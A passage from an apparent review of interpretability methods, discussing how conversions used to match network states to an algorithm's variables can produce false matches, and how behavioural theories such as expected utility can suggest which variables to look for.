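The researchers also tried this on language models, using sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model had to name the person who receives it. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records who the giver is. With a complicated conversion, it scored 100% even on models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task.

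Testing on new inputs can expose this, but only if they differ in the right way from the inputs used to fit the conversion. The conversion worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its score was low when the names hadn't appeared during fitting.

Researchers can also restrict the conversion. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of conversions. Many researchers allow only linear conversions, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of units. This restriction is reasonable because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so it can easily use anything that a weighted sum recovers. Sutter and colleagues found that scores with linear conversions followed the model's own performance more closely as it learned the task, but they admit they can't formally justify treating this as evidence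 for the linear restriction.

The restriction also excludes other ways that some networks store variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form, although in 2025 they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear conversion can mislead, by connecting causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the theory's variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

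The three-unit network shows how this can happen. Its output does not depend on unit A, which holds x + y. Suppose researchers use A, B − A and C as the new coordinates. For (1, 2, 3), all three equal 3. The researchers replace A with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), and leave the other two coordinates at 3. Converting back gives B = 3 + 9 = 12, so the network outputs 12, as predicted by the theory that it adds x and y first. The conversion has copied the sum from A, which has no effect on the output, into B, which the output depends on.

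This match would hold for every pair of inputs, so testing on new ones wouldn't expose it. To expose it, researchers would have to change unit A alone and see that the output stays at 6. Allowing only rotations would also prevent the false match here, because no rotation of these three units passes the test. But *Parasite Features* reports that rotations fail to find meaningful variables in some harder tasks. Researchers may therefore need the riskier conversions, and will then have to check each result for false matches.

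### Where does the hypothesis come from?

All these tests need a theory to start from. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that finding a part of a network that affects the output doesn't explain what that part does. They compare this with research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which brain areas were involved but understood them better only after other researchers proposed the steps that speech processing requires.

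Comparing a network's outputs with a theory can supply such a proposal. If expected utility predicts the outputs well, its variables are worth looking for inside the network, and its formula gives an exact prediction for each swap. In the lottery example, the theory predicts that 32% will choose the even chance of 100 over the sure 40. Suppose researchers find a state that seems to hold the gamble's value, and copy it in from problems with other gambles:

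| Gamble in the source problem | Output if the state holds the gamble's value | Output if it holds only the prize | Output if the network doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 160 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 25% chance of 400 | 32% | 89% | 32% |

A 25% chance of 400 has the same expected utility as an even chance of 100, so copying its value should change nothing. Copying only the prize would turn the gamble into an even chance of 400, which most people would take. Outputs of 50% and 32% would therefore support the claim that the state holds the gamble's value. A network that averages similar problems would be unlikely to produce both outputs, because it has no separate value for the gamble.

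The comparison also saves work. If a network's outputs contradict a theory on many inputs, researchers have little reason to search for that theory's variables on those inputs. If the outputs match one theory on some inputs and a different theory on others, researchers can run separate swaps for each group, which might reveal a partial match that an average score would hide.

But a theory can only suggest variables that someone has thought of. The textbook account of addition doesn't include estimating the answer's size. Researchers found the pathway that does this by tracing the model's internal activity. This finding leads to a new prediction about behaviour. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85, which is ten too low. A model that combines a poor estimate with the right last digit could just as easily answer 105.
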